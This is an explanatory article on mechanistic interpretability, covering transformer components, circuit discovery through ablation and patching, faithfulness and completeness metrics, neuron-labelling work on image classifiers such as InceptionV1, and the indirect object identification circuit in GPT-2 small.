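# Multi-stage interpretability pipelines from single neurons to network-wide circuits

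## The parts of a network and the stages of an explanation

An artificial neural network is a long chain of arithmetic operations whose numerical settings, called parameters, are learned from data. Its developers choose the architecture and the training procedure, but they do not write the rules by which the trained network turns an input into an answer, and they almost never know what those rules are. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to recover the rules by studying the parameters and the intermediate numbers the network computes.

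Most work in the field proceeds in stages. A researcher chooses which parts of the network to study, narrows them down to those that matter for some behaviour, works out how they affect one another, describes what each one does, and then intervenes on the network to test the explanation. These methods share a small vocabulary, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) sets out its current form.

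### The parts of a transformer

A neuron is one hidden unit of a network. It takes a weighted sum of the numbers it receives, adds a constant, and passes the result through a fixed nonlinear function. A common choice is ReLU, which sets negative values to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The output is the neuron's activation on that input. The units form layers, and each layer computes on the output of earlier ones.

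Most modern language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, that is, a list of numbers. At every token position this vector begins a running sum, the residual stream. Each layer then adds to the sum twice, once from its attention heads and once from its MLP layer (for "multi-layer perceptron"). If one leaves out some rescaling steps, the rule is:

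residual stream after layer *i* = residual stream after layer *i* − 1 + attention output of layer *i* + MLP output of layer *i*

The residual stream at any depth equals the original token vector plus everything that earlier components have added. This makes transformers comparatively easy to analyze, because the contribution of a single component is well defined.

An attention head moves information between token positions. For each position it computes a set of weights over the positions it can draw on, mixes information from them in those proportions, and adds the result to the residual stream. The MLP layer, by contrast, processes each position separately, and it contains the neurons. It works in two steps, where **h** is the residual stream at one position and σ is the nonlinear function:

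activations = σ(W₁**h** + b₁)

output = W₂ × activations + b₂

Each neuron's row of W₁ determines which inputs make it active, and its column of W₂ determines what it adds to the residual stream when it is. Many recent models, including Llama 3, use a gated version in which the activation is a product of two terms, but each neuron still has input and output weights that play these roles. Some papers use "neuron" more loosely. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) applies it to any single coordinate of a vector inside the model, whether or not a nonlinear function has acted on it, so neuron counts from different papers are not always comparable.

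At the end of the network, a last matrix converts the residual stream into logits, one score for each token that could come next. To measure a particular behaviour, researchers often subtract one logit from another, such as the logit of "is" from the logit of "are" after "The parents". Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, prefer this logit difference to probability. Logits are a nearly linear function of the residual stream, so a component's contribution stays roughly the same whatever the others do. By contrast, adding 2 to a logit may raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. The subtraction also cancels the effect of any component that favours both answers equally. Its weakness is that the difference also grows when an intervention lowers the wrong answer's logit without raising the right one's.

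### Circuits, and three questions about them

A graph can represent the whole computation. Its nodes are units such as neurons, attention heads or entire MLP layers, and its edges are the connections that carry one unit's output to another. A circuit is a subgraph that accounts for some behaviour. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) applies this idea to GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads. Since every component reads from the shared running sum, each one has an edge to every component in later layers, which makes the full graph very dense. A circuit is informative only if it is much smaller than the full graph. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) counts one neuron at two token positions as two nodes, because the neuron may matter at only one of them.

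Heimersheim and Nanda give an invented example in which a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head in the first layer copies the vector for "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the mixture of the two and raises the logit of "Prize". No other component matters, so the example is much simpler than a real network.

The example separates three questions that are easy to confuse. Input attribution identifies which parts of the input mattered, in this case both words. Component attribution identifies which internal parts mattered, in this case the head and the neuron. Circuit analysis explains how those parts work together. Here, the head brings "Nobel" to the place where the neuron can combine it with "Peace". Knowing only that both words mattered would not reveal where the network combined them. Some of the confusion arises because, as Barez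 and colleagues point out, the gradient calculations that score pixels or words can also score internal units.

A circuit also has to specify how its components are connected, which a list of important components does not show. Suppose that units A and B both affect an output. A may act only through B, or it may act on the output directly while B takes input from A and strengthens or weakens the result. Heimersheim and Nanda note that these two structures look identical when one intervenes only on whole components. Telling them apart requires intervening on the separate connections.

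### The stages, and why each needs the others

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a review by about thirty researchers, divides the reverse engineering of a network into three steps: decomposition, description and validation. The stages of a typical pipeline fit these steps as follows.

| Stage | What the researcher does | Step in Sharkey and colleagues |
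|---|---|---|
| Choose units | Decides whether neurons, heads, layers or learned features are the basic parts | Decomposition |
| Find those that matter | Measures each unit's effect on the behaviour and sets most units aside | Description, first pass |
| Connect them | Establishes which of the remaining units act on which | Description, first pass |
| Describe them | States what makes each unit active and what it does to later units | Description |
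| Test the description | Predicts the result of an intervention and carries it out | Validation |

The longer list is useful because it separates work that the three steps combine, and researchers use different methods for the different parts. For circuits, the review itself adds a first step, which is to choose a task and a dataset that exercises it. That choice depends on human ideas of what counts as one task, and the network may divide its work differently. The stages also don't run strictly in order. If a test fails, the researcher has to revise the description or go back and choose different units. Wang and colleagues alternated between finding heads and describing them, working backwards from the output one group at a time.

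Researchers usually label a neuron by collecting the inputs that activate it most and looking for what they have in common. This doesn't show what the neuron adds to the residual stream or which later units use it. Sharkey and colleagues therefore recommend describing a component both by what activates it and by what it causes. They also cite earlier findings that highly activating examples suggest plausible labels even for arbitrarily chosen directions in activation space, so a convincing label is weak evidence that the unit is a real part of the computation.

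Even a well-supported label may not carry over to a new setting. Induction heads are attention heads known for continuing repeated patterns. If B followed A earlier in the text, they raise the score of B when A appears again. Wang and colleagues found such heads in a circuit that picks the right name to end a sentence, where later heads used their output as a signal of where a name had first occurred. It would have been wrong to describe their role in this circuit as continuing a pattern, even though the label "induction head" was correct.

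Importance scores have the opposite gap, because they measure how much a behaviour depends on a unit but not what the unit computes. A polysemantic neuron, one that responds to several seemingly unrelated things, may matter for a reason that no one has yet identified. Scores can also be too low. When Wang and colleagues disabled all the heads that normally copy the correct name to the output, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads compensated. Automated search methods connect the important units into a subgraph for a given task, but researchers must still describe what its parts do. Descriptions also need tests, and Sharkey and colleagues complain that the field has too often treated hypotheses as conclusions.

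### Ablation and patching

In almost every test in the later stages, researchers overwrite an activation while the network runs and observe the effect on the output. The methods differ in the replacement value.

Zero ablation sets the activation to 0. It is simple, but 0 has no special meaning for most units. Wang and colleagues found the results noisy and suggested that this was because later units may rely on an earlier unit's average activation as a constant, which zero ablation removes. Mean ablation therefore substitutes the unit's average activation over some dataset, which removes the information that varies across the dataset and keeps what is constant. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024), for example, averages over 20,000 samples, separately for each token position.

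The choice between zero ablation and substituting a value from another input can change the circuit that one finds. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, show this on a tiny transformer compiled from a program, so its algorithm is known. The model outputs the fraction of characters so far that are the letter x. One of its edges carries only information about token positions, which is the same for every input. Zero ablation removes that information and breaks the model, so the edge is included in the circuit. Substituting the edge's value from another input leaves the information intact, so the edge is left out. Either answer can be right, depending on whether working out positions counts as part of the task.

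Patching replaces an activation with its value from another input. In Heimersheim and Nanda's example, a researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations. The researcher then runs it on "The Colosseum is in", overwrites a chosen activation with the saved one, and checks how far the answer moves from "Rome" towards "Paris". Because both prompts are English statements about where a landmark is, patching separates the parts that deal with the landmark from those that deal with English or with locations in general, a control that ablation doesn't allow.

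Patching can test whether an activation is necessary for a behaviour, by replacing it with the activation from an altered prompt, or sufficient, by inserting it into a run on the altered prompt to see if the behaviour returns. If a unit activates only when both of its inputs are present, corrupting either one breaks the behaviour, but restoring only one doesn't bring it back. If either input is enough, corrupting one has no effect and restoring one brings the behaviour back. In the "Nobel Peace" circuit, with random words as the altered prompt, the necessity test identifies the head, the neuron and both word vectors. The sufficiency test identifies only the neuron, because its activation already reflects all the required inputs.

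Researchers often patch in activations from many different inputs and average the effects. Mean ablation instead inserts one average activation, as *The Hydra Effect* (2023) explains. In a nonlinear network, the two methods can give different results.

*Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a survey, distinguishes the two methods more sharply, holding that ablation measures the causal importance of components while patching uncovers the causal relations between them. This seems to overstate what patching does. Patching a whole unit also measures only its importance, as the case of A and B showed. Uncovering relations requires path patching, which replaces the value along a single connection and leaves the unit's other connections unchanged.

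### Faithfulness and completeness

Once a researcher has a candidate circuit, two scores indicate how much of the behaviour it captures. Write m(M) for the average logit difference of the full model, m(∅) for the same quantity with every unit ablated, m(C) with everything outside the circuit ablated, and m(M∖C) with only the circuit ablated. Marks and colleagues define faithfulness with mean ablation as:

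faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Completeness is the same fraction for the rest of the network:

completeness = (m(M∖C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

The ideal faithfulness is 1 and the ideal completeness is 0. The name "completeness" is somewhat misleading, since a lower score is better. Arora and colleagues use the same two formulas.

Suppose that the behaviour is the choice of "are" over "is" after plural subjects, and that the four runs give these averages:

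| Run | Logit difference |
|---|---|
| Full model, m(M) | 4.0 |
| Everything ablated, m(∅) | 0.5 |
| Only the circuit kept, m(C) | 3.3 |
| Only the circuit removed, m(M∖C) | 0.9 |

faithfulness = (3.3 − 0.5) / (4.0 − 0.5) = 2.8 / 3.5 = 0.80

completeness = (0.9 − 0.5) / (4.0 − 0.5) = 0.4 / 3.5 ≈ 0.11

So the circuit alone preserves 80% of the behaviour, and the rest of the network alone preserves about 11%. The two figures need not add up to 100%. Of the 3.5-logit difference between the intact model and the fully ablated one, the circuit supplies 2.8 by itself and the remainder supplies 0.4. The other 0.3 appears only when both are intact. Subtracting m(∅) corrects for any preference the fully mean-ablated model may have for one answer simply because it retains what is common to all the inputs. Without the subtraction, the circuit would score 3.3 / 4.0, or about 0.83, and the score would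 include a preference that is present even when no unit carries any information about the particular sentence.

An older definition of completeness, which Wang and colleagues introduced and *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) adopts, is more demanding. It requires the circuit and the full model to keep behaving alike after any set of the circuit's nodes is removed from both. The newer score covers only the case where the whole circuit is removed. In the worked example, this leaves the model at 0.9 and the empty circuit at 0.5. Checking every set is infeasible for all but small circuits, because the number of sets doubles with each added node.

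Faithfulness scores can fall outside the range from 0 to 1. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024), which studies sentences that invite a wrong first reading, reports 0.20 for one sentence type and 3.48 for another. Scores above 1 are possible because some components push against the right answer, and a circuit that omits them can outperform the full model. Some tests also don't ablate everything outside the circuit. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) applies the formula to neurons in arithmetic tasks. Its baseline ablates every attention head and every neuron, but its circuit test leaves all attention heads and all neurons before layer 16 untouched. Part of the resulting score may therefore be due to components that the circuit test never removed.

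A circuit's score also depends on the method of ablation. The name-choosing circuit of Wang and colleagues recovered 87% of the model's logit difference in the original test, which used the plain ratio without a baseline. When Miller and colleagues varied the procedure, for instance by ablating edges instead of nodes or using values from other prompts instead of means, some versions gave more than 100% and others less than 0%. They also found that scores varied widely between individual prompts, with a few outliers in the tens of thousands of percent, so a circuit may match the model well on average and still match it badly on many prompts.

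## Naming neurons and reading their connections in image networks, 2013–2025

Researchers first combined these stages to study image classifiers. Most of these classifiers are convolutional networks, in which a neuron applies the same small grid of weights at every position of an image. It outputs one number per position, and together these numbers form a map of where in the image the neuron is active. Many papers call such a neuron a channel. Much of the early work is on InceptionV1, also called GoogLeNet, a Google network with about 10,000 neurons that sorts photographs into the 1,000 classes of the ImageNet dataset.

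### Labels for single neurons

The simplest way to label a neuron was to look at the photographs that activate it most. Figures that Zeiler and Fergus published in 2013 already contained hints of neurons that detect curves, according to *Curve Detectors*, a later study of InceptionV1. But images that share one property usually share others. Many of the photographs that most activate one of InceptionV1's curve neurons show clocks, so a researcher who looked only at those might conclude that the neuron detects clocks.

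Feature visualisation avoids this problem by constructing an image instead of searching for one. *Feature Visualization* (2017) describes the procedure. It starts from random noise, computes how the neuron's activation *a* would change with each pixel of the image **x**, and repeatedly adjusts all the pixels in the direction that raises it:

**x** ← **x** + step size × ∂*a*/∂**x**

Because the procedure adds only what raises the neuron's activation, the picture shows what causes the activation, without things that merely accompany those causes. Without constraints, however, the procedure mostly produces fine-grained noise that activates the neuron strongly but resembles nothing in a photograph. Researchers therefore penalise differences between neighbouring pixels, shift or rotate the image slightly before each step, or search only among images that a second, generative network can produce.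 Stronger constraints make the pictures more realistic, but more of what appears in them may then come from the constraints rather than the neuron.

A single optimised image can also mislead by showing only part of what a neuron responds to. For one InceptionV1 neuron, the image contained eyes and downward curves, which suggested the top of a dog's head. When the researchers optimised several images at once, with a reward for differences between them, some had no eyes but all showed fur. Photographs from the dataset broadly confirmed this, including one of a spoon whose colour and texture resembled dog fur.

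Both methods leave the labelling to a person. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, automated it. They merged several existing datasets into one, Broden, which marks the regions of an image that show a given object, part, material or colour, and labels textures and scenes only for whole images. For each neuron *k*, they found the activation level that it exceeds at only 0.5% of positions across the dataset. They enlarged its activation map to the size of the image and kept the region M above that level. They then compared M with the region L that shows a concept *c*:

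IoU(*k*, *c*) = Σ|M ∩ L| / Σ|M ∪ L|

The score, "intersection over union", is the area the two regions share divided by the area they cover together, with both areas summed over images. The neuron's label is the concept with the highest score, provided that score exceeds 0.04. This threshold is low, since two equally large regions that score 0.04 share less than 8% of each region's area. Bau and colleagues report that other thresholds changed the number of labelled neurons but not the ranking of the networks they compared.

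They also asked people to judge the labels for neurons in AlexNet, an older classifier, here trained to recognise scenes. Among neurons that people had already found interpretable, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels in the fifth convolutional layer, compared with 91% of labels written by humans. In the first layer, the figures were 37% and 82%. The method can assign only concepts in its dataset, Broden, which has few labels for the simple patterns that early neurons detect. It gave the texture label "chequered" to one neuron that human annotators had labelled "windows".

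The most important result for later work is that single neurons are better candidates for labels than random mixtures of neurons. Szegedy and colleagues had earlier reported that such mixtures looked just as meaningful as the neurons themselves, which would make labelling single neurons arbitrary. Bau and colleagues tested this by applying a random rotation to the 256 neurons of AlexNet's fifth convolutional layer, which replaces each neuron with a mixture of all of them. The rotated layer contains the same information, and a network can classify images from it equally well, but the number of distinct concepts with a matching unit fell by 80%. The test doesn't show that neurons are the best possible units, since it compared them only with random mixtures.

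### From neurons to weights

In Google's *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018), some of the researchers behind feature visualisation acknowledged that pictures of neurons did not explain how those neurons connect to what the network does. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, proposed to answer this by reading the weights. They made three claims, which they called speculative:

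1. Features are the fundamental unit of neural networks. A feature is a direction in a layer's activation space, often a single neuron, and researchers can rigorously study what it represents.
2. Weights connect features into circuits, which researchers can also study and understand.
3. Similar features and circuits form in different networks and on different tasks.

The essay opened a series of articles in the online journal Distill, whose contributors set out to go through InceptionV1 neuron by neuron. Their best-documented case is a family of ten neurons that detect curves, each at a different angle. Olah and colleagues give seven kinds of evidence for this label:

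| Evidence | Result for the curve neurons |
|---|---|
| Feature visualisation | The optimised images reliably contain curves |
| Photographs | Strong activations come from curves at the expected angle, moderate ones from flatter or tilted curves |
| Drawn shapes | Curves near the preferred angle activate the neuron, while straight lines and sharp corners do so only weakly |
| Rotation | As a curve turns, one neuron's activation fades and that of the next one rises |
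| Incoming weights | The weights amount to a readable method for detecting curves |
| Outgoing weights | Later neurons for circles, spirals and curved surfaces take input from the curve neurons |
| Rebuilding by hand | Neurons with hand-chosen weights behave much like the learned ones |

The first four concern what activates the neuron, and the last three concern its place in the network. Together they come close to the description by causes and effects that Sharkey and colleagues later recommended. For the last one, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues built an artificial network from scratch in *Curve Circuits* (2021). Its curve neurons approximated those of InceptionV1 across a range of angles and radii.

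*Curve Detectors* examines one of the ten neurons in more depth. Nick Cammarata, one of its authors, sorted more than 800 images by hand into curves, imperfect curves, opposing curves and unrelated images, without seeing how strongly each had activated the neuron. The strongest activations came from clear curves, but the neuron is active in only 11% of cases, and then usually weakly, often on images that Cammarata had not classed as curves. The researchers therefore weighted each activation by its size to estimate how much it contributes to what later neurons receive. By that measure, curves and imperfect curves account for 55% of the neuron's output.

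Olah and colleagues attribute the remainder to noise and labelling errors, and they show that some of the supposedly unrelated images contain faint curves that Cammarata missed. That is plausible, though 45% is a large remainder for one of the most closely studied neurons in any network. They concede that their evidence does not exclude a rare second function. Barely visible changes to a drawn curve can also move a neuron's activation by several standard deviations.

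Reading the weights works as follows. At position *p*, a neuron in a later layer computes

later(*p*) = ReLU(*b* + Σᵢ Σ_d wᵢ(*d*) × earlierᵢ(*p* + *d*))

where *i* runs over the neurons of the previous layer, *d* over the positions in a small window around *p*, and *b* is a constant. Each pair of neurons therefore has its own grid of weights, 5 × 5 in the case of the curve neurons. A positive weight means that activity of the earlier neuron at that spot raises the later one, and a negative weight means that it lowers it. Between an early curve detector and a later one for the same angle, the positive weights themselves lie along a curve. The later neuron is most active when the early one finds a short piece of curve at each point along a longer one. Early detectors for the opposite angle have negative weights along the same path. In parts of InceptionV1 two sets of weights lie between these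 layers, and the researchers multiplied them together, which ignores one ReLU in between.

The same procedure works for objects. A neuron in the middle-to-late layer mixed4c detects cars. Its main inputs include neurons for windows, car bodies and wheels, and its weights favour windows at the top of the area it covers and wheels at the bottom. The researchers could interpret these weights only because they had already labelled the inputs. In a 2020 conference talk, *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah compared a network without labels to a program whose variables have no meaningful names.

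Another circuit, which recognises dog heads, runs across four layers. It has one pathway for heads that face left and another for heads that face right. The pathways inhibit each other, and later neurons respond to heads facing either way. Olah tested this description by removing the neuron for right-facing heads and necks. The network then misclassified animals that faced right, as the description predicts.

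### A neuron for cats and cars

This approach requires every neuron in a circuit to have a usable label. *Feature Visualization* had already reported an exception, neuron 55 in layer mixed4e. When the researchers optimised several different images to activate it, some showed cats, some foxes and some cars. Olah and colleagues describe it as responding to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. They rejected the idea that these share some subtle property, such as a common shape, because the optimised images contain whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts as separate elements. They called such neurons polysemantic.

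A long label can cover all the meanings of a polysemantic neuron, but its connections are harder to interpret. If a neuron with five meanings feeds into another with five meanings, the weight between them stands for 25 possible relations, and one can't tell from the weight which of them the network relies on. Labeling every neuron would therefore not be enough to read the circuits, and the second claim of *Zoom In* depended on solving this problem.

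The car neuron in mixed4c suggested that the problem was systematic. Its strongest outgoing weights lead to several neurons in the next layer that mostly detect dogs, rather than to a better car detector. The network already had a neuron for cars alone, so the mixing can't be due to an inability to tell cars from dogs. Olah and colleagues proposed that mixing the signals saves neurons, because cars and dogs seldom appear in the same picture and later layers can separate them again. They called the phenomenon superposition. Researchers developed the idea into a theory from 2022 on and returned to the cat-and-car evidence in 2026.

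### The cost and coverage of reading by hand

By mid-2020, Olah's team believed it understood about 3,000 of InceptionV1's roughly 10,000 neurons quite well, including about 80% of those in early vision, the layers nearest the input. The project counted 1,056 neurons in the first five layers. If those are the layers Olah meant, the team understood only about a quarter of the remaining neurons, which include most of the neurons for whole objects. Olah also said that no one yet fully understood any non-trivial network.

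Olah and colleagues describe thousands of hours spent on individual neurons, and the ten curve neurons alone took up two articles. The manual labelling of 800 images covered only one of them. Cammarata found faint curves hard to judge because hours of looking at curves had produced afterimages. None of this work transfers automatically to another network. It would if the third claim, that similar features and circuits form across networks, held, but Olah and colleagues called their evidence for it anecdotal. They had also found curve detectors and a few other simple features in AlexNet, VGG19 and a ResNet, but had not compared whole circuits.

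*Zoom In* states that the curve neurons together cover every angle, but the more detailed measurements in *Curve Detectors* show two large gaps, which the paper partly explains by a separate type of neuron that detects two curves at once. Gorton's *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) later applied sparse autoencoders to the same early layers and found additional curve detectors that fill earlier gaps and that no one had noticed by examining single neurons. Even a complete set of neuron labels would have left out part of what the network represents.

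Reading connections by hand showed that weights deep inside a trained network can be intelligible. It also produced explanations precise enough to be proved wrong, since someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict the effect of editing it. Later researchers kept this standard and tried to automate the work.

### From single neurons to groups

One response to polysemantic neurons is to treat several neurons as one unit. If each neuron has several meanings but they share only one, the group may be easier to interpret than any single member. *NeurFlow* (Cao, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) automatically builds a circuit of such groups for each class that an image network recognises.

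NeurFlow takes the images that the network assigns to the class and cuts them into patches of different sizes. The "concept" of a neuron is the set of 50 patches that activate it most. The method then works backwards from the output neuron for the class. For each target neuron *a*, it looks in the preceding layer for "core concept neurons", the small set whose removal would change *a*'s top 50 patches the most. Testing every possible set would take too long, so NeurFlow scores the neurons individually and keeps the 16 with the largest absolute scores. The score uses integrated gradients. For a neuron *s* with activation *x*, it is roughly

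T(*a*, *s*) = Σ *x* × (average of ∂*a*/∂*s* as *s* rises from 0 to *x*)

summed over *a*'s top patches and over positions.

The next steps deal with multiple meanings. NeurFlow clusters each neuron's patches by the activations they produce, so that a neuron with two meanings has two clusters. It then clusters these clusters across neurons, and neurons whose patches end up together form a group. One neuron can belong to several groups. The weight of a connection from *s* to cluster *j* of neuron *a* is its share of the total score:

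w(*a*, *s*, *j*) = T(*a*, *s*, *j*) / Σ|T(*a*, *s′*, *j*)|

Three core neurons with scores of 6, 3 and −1 would receive weights of 0.6, 0.3 and −0.1. The link between two groups is the sum of the weights between their members. Finally, OpenAI's GPT-4o names each group from its patches and describes how groups in one layer contribute to those in the next.

Cao and colleagues tested the method on ResNet50 and GoogLeNet. They compared core neurons with random sets of the same size, 15,000 per layer in each network. In every layer, removing the core neurons changed the target's top patches more on average than removing random ones, and the few random sets that had a larger effect did so by negligible margins. For 50 classes, they also removed the core neurons altogether. In one late layer of GoogLeNet, this reduced accuracy to nearly zero, while removing as many random neurons had little effect.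 Keeping only the core neurons preserved accuracy much better than keeping only random ones, although accuracy became unstable with 4 or 8 neurons per target instead of 16.

Ranking neurons by weight size, as the Distill researchers had done, is a harder baseline to beat than choosing them at random. Across 100 target neurons, NeurFlow's choices left a smaller share of the original top patches in place than the weight ranking did, by 0.082 in ResNet50 and 0.013 in GoogLeNet. With 50 patches per neuron, that is a difference of about four patches in ResNet50 and less than one in GoogLeNet, the architecture on which the older method was developed. The main advantage of the gradient score may be that it also works between layers that aren't adjacent, where no direct weight exists.

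NeurFlow's clearest application is to images that ResNet50 wrongly classifies as bees. Earlier work had linked these errors to flower petals by looking for common words in image captions, which establishes only a correlation. NeurFlow found one group of neurons for pink petals and another for green backgrounds. Removing either group changed the prediction from "bee" to something else, while removing random neurons did not. But removing a whole neuron also removes any other meanings it has. NeurFlow also examines each neuron only on images of one class. For the class "car", the cat-and-car neuron would probably look like a plain car neuron, because the patches would contain few cats. This restriction reduces the problem of polysemantic neurons but doesn't solve it. Cao and colleagues also note that top patches don't show what a neuron does at weaker activations, where the curve neuron was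 hardest to explain.

Kwon, Lee and Choi, in *Granular Concept Circuits*, presented at the ICCV conference in 2025, start from a single image instead of a class and work forwards. Their method produces many small circuits, each a set of neurons in successive layers that is supposed to represent one concept in the image. It proceeds as follows:

1. Take as starting points, or roots, the neurons whose activation on this image ranks in the top 1% across all images.
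2. For each root, set its activation to zero and measure how far each neuron in the next layer falls. Count rises as zero, and divide by the total. This is the neuron sensitivity score.
3. Compute the semantic flow score, the share of the first neuron's most activating images that are also among the second neuron's.
4. Connect the two neurons if both scores exceed their thresholds. The sensitivity threshold comes from a statistical model of extreme values, and the flow threshold is the average over all neurons.
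5. Repeat from each newly connected neuron until no more connections qualify.

The method uses the second score because a neuron can depend strongly on another without any evident relation in meaning. For a photograph of a scoreboard, the method found 17 circuits, including ones for sky, flags and a clock. Because it doesn't start from a class, it can also find circuits that different classes share, such as a wheel circuit common to tanks, minibuses and moving vans.

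To test the circuits, Kwon and colleagues removed their neurons and measured the average logit over 100 images. They compared this with removing equally many neurons at random, or from outside the circuits:

| Network | Intact | Random neurons removed | Circuits removed | Same number removed outside circuits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 17.17 | 15.66 | 6.41 | 16.12 |
| ResNet101 | 17.46 | 13.80 | 6.18 | 14.58 |
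| VGG19 | 20.94 | 19.03 | 12.93 | 19.93 |
| MobileNetV3 | 17.34 | 15.01 | 12.95 | 15.88 |

Removing the circuits lowered the logit by 8.6 on average, compared with about 2.4 for random neurons. Kwon and colleagues conclude that the circuits are faithful and complete, but the test does not fully support this. Testing faithfulness as Marks and colleagues define it requires removing everything outside the circuit, and Kwon and colleagues removed only a matching number of neurons. The comparison also favours the circuits, because their roots are by definition unusually active on the image, while many random neurons are already close to zero, so setting them to zero has little effect. A fairer control would remove equally active neurons from outside the circuits.

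In another test, the researchers deleted or restored connections in the last block of ResNet50 in order of their sensitivity scores. Performance changed as expected, though slightly less sharply than with an earlier gradient-based method that finds one circuit per class. In a study with 33 participants, the circuits scored 3.65 out of 5 for relevance to the image and 4.0 for the diversity of their concepts, and 70% preferred them to those of a rival method. Such ratings measure whether people find a circuit plausible, but the network may not rely on that circuit.

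Kwon and colleagues acknowledge that strict thresholds may split one concept across several circuits. Polysemantic neurons probably make this worse. If half of a neuron's most activating images show cats and half show cars, a later neuron that responds only to cats can share at most half of those images. The flow score may then fall below the threshold, causing the method to remove a connection the network depends on.

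## Searching for the circuit behind a task in language models, 2021–2024

Researchers studying InceptionV1 labelled neurons first and then interpreted the connections between them. Work on transformers mostly reversed this order. Researchers picked a narrow task, such as choosing the right name to end a sentence, searched for the few parts of the model that perform it, and only then described those parts.

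Researchers looked for circuits in language models one task at a time, partly because of the transformer architecture. A convolutional layer reads from the layer before it, so the link between two neurons is a small grid of weights that a researcher can inspect. In a transformer, every component reads from the residual stream and therefore from everything earlier. Attention heads also draw on different positions for different prompts, so their weights alone don't show which information moves where. Another reason was the range of things a language model does. Researchers had reverse-engineered a few small models on all the inputs in their training distribution, but Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, considered this intractable for language models. They added that a clearly defined task gives a circuit that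 is easier to interpret than the mix of circuits behind a vague one.

Most of these early circuits consist of attention heads. GPT-2 small has only 144 heads, compared with about 37,000 neurons. Wang and colleagues concentrated on heads because they are the only components that move information between token positions. At each position, a head computes a query vector, a key vector and a value vector. It compares the query at one position with the keys at that position and earlier ones, gives large weights to the positions whose keys match, and brings back their values. Researchers say the head "attends to" these positions. Earlier components can affect a head only through its queries, keys and values.

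Elhage and colleagues described the simplest circuit of this kind in 2021, in a model with two layers of attention heads and no MLP layers. Barez and colleagues explain it with the sequence A B C A B, which the model should continue with C. A head in the first layer copies information about each token to the next position, so the position of C also holds information about B. An induction head in the second layer needs this copied information to find C. At the second B, its query matches the information about B stored at C's position, so the head attends to C and raises C's score.

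### The indirect object task

Wang and colleagues looked for a circuit that performs a task called indirect object identification in a model that OpenAI had trained on ordinary text. A typical prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right continuation is "Mary", the indirect object, and the main wrong one is "John", the subject. The researchers generated the prompts from 15 templates, 100 first names and short lists of places and objects. Every name is a single token, and either name can come first.

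Over 100,000 prompts, the logit of the right name exceeded that of the subject by 3.56 on average, a difference that makes the right name about 35 times as probable. The right name was more probable than the subject on 99.3% of prompts, but its average probability was only 49% because other words can also follow. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), which still uses the task to study the model's errors, reports an accuracy of 79.7%. This figure is probably lower because the right name must be more probable than every other token, not just the subject, to count as correct.

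Each prompt has a counterfactual partner with three unrelated names in the same template, such as "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Charlie gave a drink to". No name occurs twice, so there is no right answer, but the grammar is unchanged and a name is still a likely continuation. Wang and colleagues also used these prompts for mean ablation. An average over the original prompts would have retained the information that a name is repeated, because every original prompt repeats one. They averaged within each template because the same position may hold a verb in one template and a conjunction in another.

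### Path patching from the output backwards

To find the connections, Wang and colleagues introduced path patching. It measures how strongly one head, the sender, acts on a chosen receiver, which is either the final residual stream or the queries, keys or values of later heads:

1. Run the model on the counterfactual prompt and save the sender's output.
2. Run it on the original prompt and save the outputs of all heads.
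3. Run it on the original prompt again with the sender's counterfactual output, while holding every other head at its saved value. Record what would reach the receiver.
4. Run the original prompt a last time, give the receiver the recorded input, let everything after it respond, and measure the logit difference.

Holding the other heads fixed in step 3 blocks every route that passes through a third head. The outputs of the MLP layers can still change, so this method treats neurons as part of the connections between heads rather than as nodes of the circuit.

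Wang and colleagues first used the final residual stream as the receiver and averaged over more than 200 pairs of prompts. Patching any of three heads, 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (the layer, then the head, both counted from zero), sharply lowered the logit difference. These heads attended mostly to "Mary", with an average weight of 0.59. To test whether they copy names in general, the researchers took the vector at a name's position, applied each head's weights as if it attended only to that name, and converted the result to logits. The name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The researchers called these three heads name movers. Two other heads, 10.7 and 11.10, also attended to names but lowered their logits. The researchers speculate that such negative heads limit the model's loss when it makes confident mistakes.

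The next question was why the name movers attend to "Mary" and not to "John". With their queries as the receiver, path patching found four heads that attend from the last position to the second "John". When the researchers patched all four, the name movers attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary". These S-inhibition heads ("S" for subject) in turn take input from heads that are active at the second "John" and detect the repetition. The full circuit has 26 heads in seven classes:

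| Class | Heads | Role in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | Copy "John" to the position after its first occurrence |
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | Signal at the second "John" that the name has occurred before, and where |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Produce a similar signal with the help of the previous-token heads |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Carry the signal to the last position, where it reduces the name movers' attention to "John" |
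| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Matter mainly after ablation of the name movers |

Together, the heads carry out a simple algorithm: find the names, discard any that occur twice, and output the one that is left.

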